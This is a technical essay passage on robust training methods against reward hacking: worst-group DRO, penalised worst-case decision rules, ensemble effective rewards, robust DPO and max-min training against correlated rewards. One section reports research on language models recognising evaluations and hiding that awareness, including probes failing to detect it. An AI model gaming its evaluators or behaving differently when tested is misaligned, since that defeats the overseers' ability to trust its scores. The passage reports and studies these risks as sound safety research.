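Sagawa and colleagues saw a related failure in 2019 when they tested *group DRO*, their worst-group training method. They built a set of bird photographs, Waterbirds, in which most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land, so a network can do well on average by looking at the background. In another dataset, MultiNLI, the network decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are common in the contradictions, which makes them a misleading shortcut.

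As with the celebrity photographs, accuracy on the test set's worst group depended heavily on how closely the network could fit its training data.

| Task | Setting | Average-loss training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | Strong penalty on large parameters | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 65.7% | 66.4% |
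| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With standard settings, both kinds of training reached at least 99% training accuracy in every group. A network that classifies every training example correctly has almost no loss on any group, so it is close to optimal for both the average and the worst case. The worst-case objective therefore changes little. It made almost no difference to the worst group's test accuracy on MultiNLI, though it helped somewhat on Waterbirds. A strong penalty or early stopping prevents the network from fitting every group at once. Lowering the loss on one group can then raise it on another, and group DRO keeps the loss on rare groups down.

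Fixed weights were a less dependable substitute. Sagawa and colleagues tuned each method and found that sampling all groups equally often came within six percentage points of group DRO on the two image tasks. On MultiNLI, equal sampling reached only 64.8% on the worst group, compared with 77.7% for group DRO and 66.4% for ordinary training.

A policy can satisfy each evaluator separately, just as a classifier can satisfy each group, and the minimum then no longer constrains how the model's behaviours fit together. But the classifiers had correct labels and failed only on new images and sentences, whereas a policy that exploits each evaluator in turn already has low true quality on its training prompts.

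### Models that recognise evaluations

Recent evidence suggests that language models are good at telling tests from ordinary use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked questions designed to reveal which was which. The chance that a model rated a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing. In each of the three closed model families, the newest model tested scored highest.

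Awareness of this kind can grow during training. *EvalDetectBench* cites Anthropic's report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being evaluated in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later. This has already affected safety testing. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one frontier model because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

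A model may also mention being tested less often while getting better at recognising tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute on Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. When the testers asked after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation, the rate of correct detection rose from 12.5% for Opus 4.5 to 45.5% for Opus 4.6. The rate at which the model raised the subject unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

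It is less clear how models act when they recognise a test. *EvalDetectBench* measures only their ability to recognise one. Donnelly and colleagues cite experiments in which strengthening or weakening a model's awareness of a test changed its safety-related behaviour, in different directions for different models. They also cite a study of open-weight models in which inserting or removing remarks about being tested had little or no effect on the answers.

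Most of this work is about telling evaluation from deployment, which affects whether good behaviour in training will carry over to users. There is less evidence that models can tell one evaluator from another. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites a finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet often understood the precise purpose of an alignment test, which suggests that models can distinguish kinds of evaluation. A direct experiment would change only the evaluator, as *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) does by telling some models in a debate that university researchers are observing them and others that an automated auditing system is. A policy in training would have to infer which evaluator is scoring it, but it could learn the cues from thousands of rewards.

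### Hiding the evaluator, or using all of them

Developers can hide which evaluator will score a response by drawing all the prompts from one pool and choosing the evaluator at random after the policy has responded. Nothing in the prompt then predicts the evaluator, so the policy has to respond in a way that serves them all. This restores the compromise that the worst average score depends on, but it doesn't prevent reward hacking, because the even mix of tricks still averages 0.75 with each evaluator.

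The random choice of evaluator has to be independent of the prompt, because hiding the choice from the policy isn't enough. Sagawa and colleagues' networks never received the group label as an input, but the background that partly defines the group was visible in every photograph. Similarly, if coding prompts usually go to the test suite, a policy can learn to predict the evaluator from the prompt.

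The other solution is to have every evaluator score every response, so there is no evaluator identity to hide. This works only if developers also take the minimum score on each response. If they average each evaluator's scores first and then take the minimum, the mix of tricks still wins. With the average worst score, tricks A and B are each worth 0.5 on every prompt, whatever the policy knows about its evaluators. The method requires evaluators that can judge the same work, and a test suite can't score an essay.

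Neither method hides the fact that the policy is in training. Developers can use prompts from real conversations, but small traces may still reveal the setting. *EvalDetectBench* found that 11% of the variation in how test-like real transcripts seemed came from which model had written the replies. The effect remained even when another model rewrote up to the last nine messages.

Developers also have no dependable way yet to check whether a policy still recognises its tests. Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, while keeping the subject out of its written reasoning. When the prompt identified it as a model with this habit, it marked 99.7% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and 14.8% of a sample of real conversations. The researchers used the symbol as a label for each response and tested whether three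 families of methods for reading a model's internal activations could recover it. None did so reliably, even though the model was relying on cues as plain as the format of an exam question.

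## Penalised worst cases, between the average and the minimum

The minimum lets one harsh evaluator set a response's score, however many others score it higher. With the average, high scores from enough fooled evaluators can outweigh a low score from one that flags a problem. Decision theorists have a family of rules between these extremes, in which the adversary can still shift weight towards the models that make an option look bad, but incurs a penalty that grows with the size of the shift.

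### Charging the adversary a price

The general form comes from Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini, whose 2006 theory covers what economists call *variational preferences*. As Bariletto and colleagues summarise it, the value of an act $f$ is

$$V(f)=\min_{P}\bigl\{\mathbb{E}_P[u(f)]+c(P)\bigr\}.$$

The minimum runs over all probability models, and $c(P)\geq 0$ is the penalty for using model $P$. The objective is the max-min rule when the penalty is zero inside some set and infinite outside it, and ordinary expected utility when that set contains only one model.

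Hansen and Sargent's *multiplier preferences* start from a single central model $P_0$ and set the price at $\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0)$, so a high $\lambda$ keeps the adversary close to $P_0$. This version has a simple solution. Let $P^*$ be the central model after multiplying each state's probability by $e^{-u(f)/\lambda}$ and rescaling. Writing out the definition of the divergence gives, for every $P$,

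$$\mathbb{E}_P[u(f)]+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0)=-\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_{P_0}\bigl[e^{-u(f)/\lambda}\bigr]+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P^*).$$

The last term is never negative and is zero when $P=P^*$, so the adversary chooses $P^*$ and the act's value is the first term on the right.

With a penalty, preferences can depend on the size of the stakes. In the 90-ball urn, with a central model of 30 balls of each colour and $\lambda=\$90$, the \$90 bet on blue is worth \$21.30, so the person would rather have \$25 in cash. But a one-in-ten chance of the bet is worth \$2.90 and a one-in-ten chance of the cash is worth \$2.50, so the preference reverses, which seems reasonable to me. Certainty independence, Gilboa and Schmeidler's main axiom, rules out this reversal. Variational preferences satisfy a weaker axiom, which requires only that the preference between two mixtures stay the same when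 the constant act in both is replaced by another and the proportions don't change.

 When little is at stake, a wrong model can do little harm.

However, a multiplier rule with one central model can't reproduce the common choices on Ellsberg's urn. All the bets have the same prize, so each bet's value depends only on its central probability of winning, and the rule ranks the bets in the same order as expected value. Andrews, Li and Shang (2026), in *Misspecification-Averse Estimation*, trace this property to the *sure-thing principle*, under which the choice between two acts doesn't depend on states where they give the same result. They propose a *constrained multiplier* rule, in which the adversary can't change whatever the person trusts and incurs a penalty for changing anything else. On the urn, the person trusts that 30 balls are red.

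### When every model on the list may be wrong

What matters more for training is that the max-min rule gives no guarantee if the true model is outside the set. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, address this problem. Their decision maker has a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of *structured* models, each with some scientific or practical rationale, but fears that none of them is correct. The adversary can therefore use any other model too, at a price that depends on its distance from the nearest structured one:

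$$V(f)=\min_P\Bigl\{\mathbb{E}_P[u(f)]+\min_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}c(P,Q)\Bigr\}.$$

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call the additional models a "protective belt". If the penalty is $\lambda$ times the KL divergence, the value is the lowest multiplier value over the structured models. The table applies four rules to the \$90 bets, with $\lambda=\$90$ in the rules that include a penalty.

| Rule | Red | Blue | Red or yellow | Blue or yellow |
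|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum over 20 to 40 blue balls | 30 | 20 | 50 | 60 |
| Multiplier centred on 30 blue balls | 21.3 | 21.3 | 49.2 | 49.2 |
| The same, with 30 red balls fixed | 30 | 22.8 | 52.8 | 60 |
| Minimum over 20 to 40, with a protective belt | 21.3 | 13.6 | 38.9 | 49.2 |

Every rule except the plain multiplier ranks red above blue and "blue or yellow" above "red or yellow". In the last row, even the bet on red loses value, because the adversary can also vary the number of red balls.

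Within this framework, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that certainty independence implies the plain max-min rule. Someone who accepts that axiom is cautious about which model on the list is right, but makes no allowance for the whole list being wrong. *Misspecification Averse Preferences* (Maselli, 2025) separates the two kinds of caution completely. The person first computes a penalised value for each structured model, then combines these values using a method that can range from the average to the minimum. Developers could likewise choose how much to distrust each evaluator separately from choosing how to combine the evaluators.

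The price also produces a guarantee that doesn't require the true model to be on the list. Andrews and colleagues state it for losses. In terms of utility, it says that for every model $P$,

$$\mathbb{E}_P[u(f)]\;\geq\;V(f)-c(P),$$

which follows directly from the definition of $V$ as a minimum. Suppose the urn holds 10 blue balls and 50 yellow ones. The nearest structured model has 20 blue balls, and the price of moving from it to the true model is \$4.20. The protective belt therefore guarantees that the bet on blue is worth at least \$13.60 − \$4.20, or \$9.40, and its true value is \$10. The max-min rule gave \$20.

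### An effective reward for uncertain scores

Developers can apply a penalty either to each evaluator's average score or to the scores of each response. The order matters for the same reason as with the minimum. If developers average first, the even mix of tricks A and B still beats the honest solution, whatever the size of the penalty.

Hahami and colleagues work with individual responses. Suppose $K$ reward models give a response the scores $r_1,\dots,r_K$, and treat these as equally likely values of its reward. An adversary who reweights them pays $\beta$ per unit of KL divergence from equal weights. This is the multiplier problem with scores in place of utilities, so the solution is

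$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\Bigl(\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^K e^{-r_i/\beta}\Bigr).$$

Training then uses this *effective reward* $\tilde r$ as the response's score. Three familiar rules follow from it:

- **The mean.** For large $\beta$, $e^{-r_i/\beta}$ is close to $1-r_i/\beta$, and $\tilde r$ approaches the average score $\mu$.
- **The minimum.** For small $\beta$, the lowest score dominates the sum. If $m$ members give that score, $\tilde r$ is approximately $r_{\min}+\beta\log(K/m)$, which approaches $r_{\min}$.
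- **The variance penalty.** Expanding the logarithm gives $\tilde r=\mu-\sigma^2/(2\beta)+\kappa_3/(6\beta^2)-\cdots$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the scores and $\kappa_3$ measures their skew. Dropping everything after the second term leaves the mean minus a multiple of the variance. This is exact if the scores follow a normal distribution.

If eight of ten reward models give a response a score of 1 and the other two give it 0, the mean score is 0.8, the minimum is 0, and the population variance is 0.16.

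| $\beta$ | Adversary's weight on the two low members | Effective reward | Variance formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 40% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 0.2 | 97% | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| 0.05 | over 99.9% | 0.08 | −0.80 |

The effective reward stays between the minimum and the mean, but the variance formula drops below the lowest score once $\beta$ is under 0.1, which no weighted average of the ten members' scores could do. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues help explain this failure by showing that, for some sets of scores, the variance formula is an exact worst case when the penalty is proportional to the chi-squared divergence, which is half the average squared proportional change in the weights. The adversary then multiplies member $i$'s weight by $1-(r_i-\mu)/\beta$. In this example, that factor becomes negative for the eight high members once $\beta$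 is below 0.2, so the formula no longer corresponds to valid weights. If the weights can't go below zero, the chi-squared worst case at $\beta=0.1$ is 0.20.

$\beta$ also determines whether a trick gets a lower effective reward than the honest solution. In the programming example, trick A scores 1.0 and 0.5 with the two evaluators. Its effective reward is below the honest solution's 0.70 only if $\beta$ is less than about 0.61.

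Hahami and colleagues suggest using the same $\beta$ that developers already have to choose for the penalty $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which training commonly includes to keep the policy close to the reference policy. They note that the two values could differ. With this penalty, the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by $e^{\tilde r/\beta}$ and rescales. At $\beta=0.1$, the factor is 5 for the response in the table and 1 for a response that every member scores at 0. If training used the mean score instead, the factor for the response in the table would be about 3,000.

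The same paper derives a rule with the opposite sign. Suppose $e^{r/\beta}$ is the probability that a response with reward $r$ counts as optimal, with rewards shifted so that none is above zero. Averaging this probability over the uncertain reward gives an effective reward of $\beta\log\mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta}]$, which is higher than the mean. Disagreement among the reward models now raises a response's effective reward, and the factor in the example rises to about 17,600. The mathematics doesn't determine which sign is right. The argument for pessimism is that training selects for overrated responses, so a high average is less trustworthy when the reward models disagree.

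The paper reports no training experiment, and its formula is only as reliable as the spread of scores it uses. With five reward models, the estimated variance has a relative error of about 71%. Ordinary reward-model training also discards information about uncertainty, because it gives a pair on which people split 51 to 49 the same label as one on which they split 99 to 1.

### Experiments with ensembles

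Coste and colleagues tested the variance penalty alongside the mean and the minimum in their 2023 ensemble experiments. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, their reward models had between 7 million and 1.3 billion, and the gold reward model had 7 billion. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the preference labels, because human raters disagree on roughly that share of pairs. The reward models picked the preferred response in 60% to 75% of validation pairs.

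The variance penalty performed much like the minimum. It avoided the late decline that occurred with the mean when labels were flipped, and in PPO training it needed a KL penalty of only 0.01 to prevent a decline. Ensembles of four and five members performed about equally well, and ensembles of three performed noticeably worse.

Their measurements of disagreement are the best evidence for how the penalty works. With flipped labels, PPO training on the mean multiplied the variance among the reward models by about 2.5, while training with a variance penalty of weight 0.1 raised it by only about 20%. The policy trained on the mean had moved towards responses on which the reward models disagreed, where one would expect to find exploits of individual models.

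These results don't support the suggestion that one $\beta$ can serve both purposes. A KL penalty of 0.01 would imply a variance weight of $1/(2\times 0.01)=50$, 500 times the weight in that run. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that a freely chosen weight may compensate for badly calibrated variances.

A 2026 comparison by Wang and colleagues was less favourable to ensembles. For a policy with half a billion parameters, the variance penalty again did slightly better than the ensemble mean, with a peak gold reward of 1.00 against 0.94, but PPO with a single reward model reached 1.20. Part of the discrepancy may come from the measure. Coste and colleagues mostly compared quality at the end of training, so a method scored higher if it prevented a late decline. Preventing that decline does not raise a peak score. Developers could in principle avoid the decline by stopping at the peak, but they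 would need a reliable measure of true quality to know when to stop.

### What reweighting leaves out

If all ten reward models score a response 1, every weighting of them also gives 1, so the effective reward is 1 for any $\beta$. Trick C likewise keeps its score of 0.9, since both evaluators give it that score. A KL penalty is infinite for any model that assigns positive probability to something the central model assigns zero, so the adversary can only reweight scores that some member gives. A later section covers ensembles whose members err together.

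A *Wasserstein* distance removes this restriction by penalising how far values move. The adversary could then consider a score of 0.6 even if every reward model gave 1. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contrasts the two distances in this way and stresses that both the type and the size of the ambiguity set determine which changes a method guards against.

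But an adversary that can change scores still has no information about which scores are wrong. If it can lower the score of every response by $\delta$, every policy's worst-case value falls by $\delta$ and the ranking of policies stays the same. Limiting the total change across all responses to a prompt, as Wang and colleagues do, doesn't solve this, because the worst-case value then favours spreading probability over more responses, honest or not.

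Reweighting can also change nothing even when evaluators disagree with the policy. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, study classifiers and an adversary who reweights the training distribution within a fixed KL divergence, or another divergence of the same family. Errors count as 1 and correct answers as 0, so the adversary moves weight from correct answers to errors. For a given limit, the amount it can move depends only on the error rate. With a KL limit of 0.1, an error rate of 10% becomes about 26% in the worst case, and 20% becomes about 40%. Hu and colleagues prove that the worst-case error rate ranks classifiers in the same order as the ordinary error rate, until the worst case reaches 100% and can't distinguish them. The plain multiplier rule failed on Ellsberg's urn for the same reason, since the bets there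 also had only two outcomes.

If a verifier only accepts or rejects, and an adversary reweights the policy's prompts and responses together, the worst-case acceptance rate rises whenever the ordinary rate does. Robust training then has the same optimum as ordinary training, including any exploit the verifier accepts.

Hu and colleagues show that the smoother losses usually used to train classifiers don't solve the problem. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, robust training still leads to the best classifier for the original distribution. More generally, for classifiers with a single numerical output, any solution that robust training converges to is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss, which makes training more sensitive to outliers. Andrews and colleagues find a similar result in statistical estimation. For squared error in large samples,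 the ordinary maximum-likelihood estimator remains optimal against an adversary limited only by a KL penalty.

Hu and colleagues propose restricting the adversary with assumptions about how the distribution might change. For example, the adversary in Sagawa and colleagues' group DRO can reweight whole groups of images but not individual ones.

### Robust training on preference data

Most recent tests of these penalties on language models concern changes in people's preferences. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains a policy on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, without a separate reward model. The loss for a pair is high if the policy favours the rejected response more than the reference policy does. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) adds an adversary that changes the distribution of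 pairs. In the KL version, a pair with loss $\ell_i$ gets a weight proportional to $e^{\ell_i/\tau}$, and a smaller $\tau$ allows more extreme weights. In the Wasserstein version, the adversary can alter the pairs themselves, and the paper approximates this by penalising losses that change sharply when a pair changes slightly.

In one experiment, Xu and colleagues trained a small model on preferences that mostly favoured text expressing fear, then tested it on preferences that increasingly favoured anger. Ordinary DPO did best when the test matched the training data but got worse as the preferences changed, while both robust versions remained stable. On public benchmarks, the KL version raised an 8-billion-parameter model's instruction-following score from 0.62 to as much as 0.75 and its mathematics score from 0.03 to as much as 0.24, but lowered its multistep reasoning score from 0.44 to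 0.36 or less.

Robustness may also require more data. Xu and colleagues' theoretical bound on the error in the policy's parameters shrinks with the fourth root of the number of preference pairs, compared with the square root for ordinary DPO. Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as many pairs instead of four. Xu and colleagues don't know whether a better analysis would close the gap.

Later methods give the adversary more structure. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) divides each response into spans and gives more weight to spans with high losses, using either a KL or a chi-squared divergence, and reports improvements under distribution shift. *TPO* (2026) models shifts at three levels, including changes in the mix of user groups and in the prompts each group writes. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the Wasserstein methods as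 a hedge against shifted preference data, by analogy with controllers that hedge against changes in the system they control.

This kind of hedge helps if the training labels are right for the people who gave them but other users want something different. It may not help against reward hacking, which Xu and colleagues leave to future work. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* warns that preference labels can be systematically wrong, and the KL weighting can make such errors worse. Suppose a policy gives the honest response in each pair a 55% chance of being the preferred one. The loss is 0.60 if the rater preferred the honest response and 0.80 if the rater wrongly preferred a flattering one. At $\tau=0.1$, the mildest setting in Xu and colleagues' benchmark tests, a wrong label gets 7.4 times the weight of a correct one. If one label in ten is wrong, the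 wrong labels get about 45% of the total weight.

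## The worst case over every reward that correlates with the proxy

An adversary that can lower every score by the same amount doesn't help against exploits. In the most direct use of the worst-case rule against reward hacking, Liu and colleagues train a policy against the worst reward function that correlates with the proxy on the reference policy's behaviour. Developers often know that what they want meets this condition, because they usually choose a proxy that tracked it in the behaviour they had seen. The proxy's errors then can't be large on things the reference policy does often, but they may be very large on things it does rarely.

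### A penalty for unfamiliar behaviour

Laidlaw and colleagues had already built a training method on this idea, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), but without an adversary. ORPO trains on one proxy reward and subtracts a penalty when the policy's *occupancy measure* differs from the reference policy's. The occupancy measure $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ is the share of its time that a policy spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later steps counting for less. For a chatbot that answers single prompts, it is the distribution of prompts and responses.

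Let $L=\mu_\pi/\mu_{\text{ref}}$, so that $L=2$ for anything the trained policy does twice as often as the reference policy. The penalty uses the chi-squared divergence, this time without the factor of one half in the earlier definition:

$$\chi^2=\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\bigl[(L-1)^2\bigr].$$

Let $g$ be the *proxy gain*, the rise in average proxy reward over the reference policy, measured in standard deviations of the proxy under that policy. Let $r$ be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the reference policy, and $\sigma^*$ the standard deviation of the true reward there. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

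$$\frac{J^*(\pi)-J^*(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\sigma^*}\;\geq\;\frac1r\Bigl(g-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}\Bigr).$$

ORPO maximises the expression in brackets. If that expression is positive, the true reward has improved. Developers who know $r$ can check this without observing the true reward.

The usual KL penalty grows with the logarithm of $L$, whereas chi-squared grows with $L$. The policy that raised an exploit's frequency from one in a million responses to almost one in ten has a KL divergence of only 1 but a chi-squared divergence of about 9,000.

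Comparing occupancy measures instead of just actions matters when small changes in behaviour add up. In a simulator of diabetes care, a policy can give slightly less insulin at each step, so that its actions stay close to the reference policy's but the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. When Laidlaw and colleagues applied the chi-squared penalty to actions alone, the median true reward was −74,800, below the reference policy's −72,600. Applying the penalty to occupancy measures raised the median to −47,600. For single-prompt chatbots the two versions are the same, and chi-squared scored 16.94 against 16.81 for KL, a difference smaller than the KL runs' spread across random seeds. These figures use the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, which developers wouldn't know.

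### Deriving the worst reward

Liu and colleagues ask what the worst possible true reward would be for a given policy. Write $z$ for the proxy after subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation under the reference policy, so that $g=\mathbb{E}_\pi[z]$. The ambiguity set contains every reward function $R$ with

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[R]=0,\qquad \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[R^2]=1,\qquad \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[Rz]=r.$$

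The first two conditions only fix the scale. Liu and colleagues find the minimum with Lagrange multipliers and then use geometry to confirm that it is global. The geometry also gives a shorter derivation.

Start by writing the policy's average reward as an average over the reference policy's behaviour:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[LR].$$

Next, split the reward into the part that the proxy predicts and a remainder,

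$$R=r\,z+\sqrt{1-r^2}\;e,$$

where $e$ has mean 0, variance 1 and no correlation with $z$ under the reference policy. The adversary can choose any $e$ with these properties. Split the change in behaviour in the same way:

$$L=1+g\,z+D.$$

Here $gz$ is the change that produces the proxy gain and $D$ is everything else the policy has changed. $D$ has mean 0 and no correlation with $z$, so the average of $D^2$ is $\chi^2-g^2$. When we multiply $L$ by $R$ and average, the cross terms vanish:

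$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R]=r\,g+\sqrt{1-r^2}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[De].$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the last average can't be lower than $-\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}$, and it reaches that value when $e$ is a negative multiple of $D$. The worst reward is therefore

$$R_{\text{worst}}=r\,z-\sqrt{1-r^2}\;\frac{D}{\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}}.$$

It is low wherever the policy does something more often than the proxy gain accounts for. Training against it means solving

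$$\max_\pi\;\Bigl[r\,g-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}\Bigr].$$

Theorem 1 in Liu and colleagues follows directly. If the true reward belongs to the set, it can't do worse than the set's minimum, so

$$\frac{J^*(\pi)-J^*(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\sigma^*}\;\geq\; r\,g-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}.$$

The theorem also requires that the policy do nothing the reference policy never does.

The new objective differs from ORPO's in two ways. First, when it is divided by $r$, its penalty has weight $\sqrt{1-r^2}/r$ instead of $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. The two weights are close at $r=0.9$ (0.48 and 0.44) but not at $r=0.4$ (2.29 and 0.92). Second, it subtracts $g^2$ under the square root, so it doesn't penalise the part of the divergence that the policy needs for its proxy gain.

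### How far a policy can move

The bound is useful against reward hacking only if it isn't negative. It is at least zero when $r\,g\geq\sqrt{1-r^2}\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}$. This requires $g\geq 0$, and squaring both sides and rearranging gives

$$\chi^2\;\leq\;\frac{g^2}{1-r^2}.$$

The allowance is 1.19 times the squared proxy gain at $r=0.4$ and 5.26 times at $r=0.9$. A gain of $g$ requires a divergence of at least $g^2$, since the average of $D^2$ can't be negative. So at $r=0.4$, a policy can diverge from the reference policy by at most 19% more than this minimum.

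Laidlaw's bound reaches zero at the same point and is lower everywhere else. The two bounds are equivalent as tests of whether a given policy has improved, but training on them leads to different policies.

The programming example illustrates the condition. The reference policy is the stronger of the two earlier ones, with 89% honest solutions, 10% failed attempts and 1% trick A. Developers again train on evaluator 1, so $r=0.947$. Gains are in standard deviations of the proxy, and the last two columns are in points of true quality.

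| Policy | Proxy gain | Chi-squared | Allowance | Guaranteed change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always honest | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.90 | +0.035 | +0.052 |
| Always trick A | 2.25 | 99 | 49 | −0.148 | −0.148 |
| 98.2% honest, 1.8% trick A | 0.34 | 0.12 | 1.12 | +0.048 | +0.048 |

Ordinary training would select trick A. The worst-case objective selects the policy in the last row, which has a true quality of 0.696. This policy uses trick A slightly more often than the reference policy, because some rewards in the set score the trick highly.

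This protection doesn't require a second evaluator that scores the trick low. If the rare exploit is trick C, which both evaluators score at 0.9, the correlation with true quality drops to 0.87. The allowance for a policy that always uses trick C is then 11, and the divergence is again 99.

### Penalties as hidden adversaries

The adversary has turned into a penalty, and earlier work had found that this happens quite generally. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021) treats penalties on policies as a form of protection against changes in the reward. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (2021) proves that training against a set of rewards is equivalent to training on one reward with a penalty. The central step is short. If the true reward is the proxy $R_0$ plus an unknown change $\Delta$ from a set $\mathcal{U}$, then

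$$\min_{\Delta\in\mathcal{U}}\mathbb{E}_\pi[R_0+\Delta]=\mathbb{E}_\pi[R_0]-\max_{\Delta\in\mathcal{U}}\mathbb{E}_\pi[-\Delta].$$

The last term depends only on the policy and the set, so it acts as a penalty. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023), a later version of the work, notes that policy iteration, a standard way of solving such problems, converges at the same rate with the adversary as without it.

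Developers who use a KL penalty are therefore already training against an adversary, whether or not they think of it that way. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022) analyses which changes in reward this adversary can make. For a single prompt and a penalty of weight $\beta$, it can reduce the reward of each response $y$ by any amounts $d(y)$, some of them possibly negative, that satisfy

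$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\bigl[e^{d(y)/\beta}\bigr]\leq 1.$$

The reduction for a response with reference probability $p$ then can't exceed $\beta\log(1/p)$. With $\beta=0.1$, this limit is 1.38 for an exploit that occurs once in a million responses, so the policy can still gain from the exploit if the reward error is larger.

The correlation condition allows far larger errors because it limits only the average squared error. When $r=0.4$, the true reward of the same exploit could be more than 900 standard deviations below the value implied by the proxy. This is why the method discourages rare behaviour so strongly and why its worst cases can be extreme.

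Liu and colleagues point out that in most earlier equivalence results, the adversary can set the reward in each state separately. Their own correlation condition links the states, because a large error in one limits how large the errors in the others can be. So they had to derive the penalty directly.

### Restricting the adversary to known features

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a very broad set can make the policy too cautious and that the worst reward may be implausible. Their second method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features,

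$$R(s,a)=\sum_i\theta_i\,\phi_i(s,a),\qquad \theta_i\geq 0.$$

In the traffic simulator, for example, the proxy's features are speed, smooth acceleration and the distance between vehicles. The adversary can change how much each feature matters, subject to the same conditions on mean, variance and correlation, but it can't add new features to the reward.

The weights have no general closed-form solution. Liu and colleagues first transform the features so that, under the reference policy, each has an average square of 1 and the average product of any two is 0. The best weight for each transformed feature then has a simple formula. They set any negative weights to zero and use a numerical solver to find the remaining multipliers. This isn't quite the same as the original restriction, because each transformed feature mixes the original ones, and a positive weight on the mixture can mean a negative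 weight on one of the original features.

Developers can use the resulting weights to find flaws in the proxy. In a simulated pandemic, for example, the proxy leaves out the political cost of lockdowns. When Liu and colleagues included political cost among the features and calculated the worst-case weights for the ORPO policy, it received one of the two largest. Developers could respond by adding it to the proxy, but the weights can reveal an omission only if someone has thought to list the missing feature.

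### Experiments in five environments

Liu and colleagues tested both methods with five random seeds, training only on the proxy in every case. Besides the traffic simulator, they used these environments:

- **Pandemic.** The policy sets the level of lockdown.
- **Glucose.** The policy gives insulin. The proxy counts only the patient's expected costs, while the true reward measures health risk.
- **Tomatoes.** A robot waters plants on a grid. The proxy gives a bonus for standing at a sprinkler, where all the plants appear to be watered.
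- **RLHF.** A language model with 1.4 billion parameters answers prompts. A reward model with 70 million parameters is the proxy, and one with 8 billion stands in for the truth.

One baseline was the original ORPO. Like the new method, it needs an estimate of $L$. In the larger simulators, this estimate comes from a *discriminator*, a network trained to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. Liu and colleagues found that ORPO's discriminator had hardly learned anything. In the traffic simulator, its loss stayed near 1.4, the level expected from guessing, and longer training reduced it to below 0.2. They therefore added a second baseline, ORPO*, which uses ORPO's objective with a properly trained discriminator. The extra training takes a long time in some environments, and in the glucose environment it raised the total time from about 7 hours to 37.

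The table gives worst-case returns, calculated with the $r$ chosen for each environment. The reference policy scores exactly 0 on this scale.

| Environment | $r$ | ORPO | ORPO* | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | −19,600 | −13,500 | −268 |
| Pandemic | 0.7 | −5,310,000 | −4,460,000 | −63 |
| Glucose | 0.9 | −27.5 | −8.8 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 0.4 | −1.51 | −1.09 | −1.37 |
| RLHF | 0.4 | −1.84 | – | −0.10 |

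Max-min training has a better worst case than ORPO in every environment, and a better one than ORPO* in every environment except tomato. It trains on this quantity, so we would expect a large advantage if the optimiser works. That advantage doesn't establish that the policies are better by the standard the designers care about. For that we need the true returns, given here on their original scales.

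| Environment | Reference | ORPO | ORPO* | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | **−666** | −799 | −750 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.06 | **−11.01** |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.3 | **−48.2** |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | **9.10** | 7.96 | 8.24 |
| RLHF | 15.97 | **16.51** | – | 16.32 |

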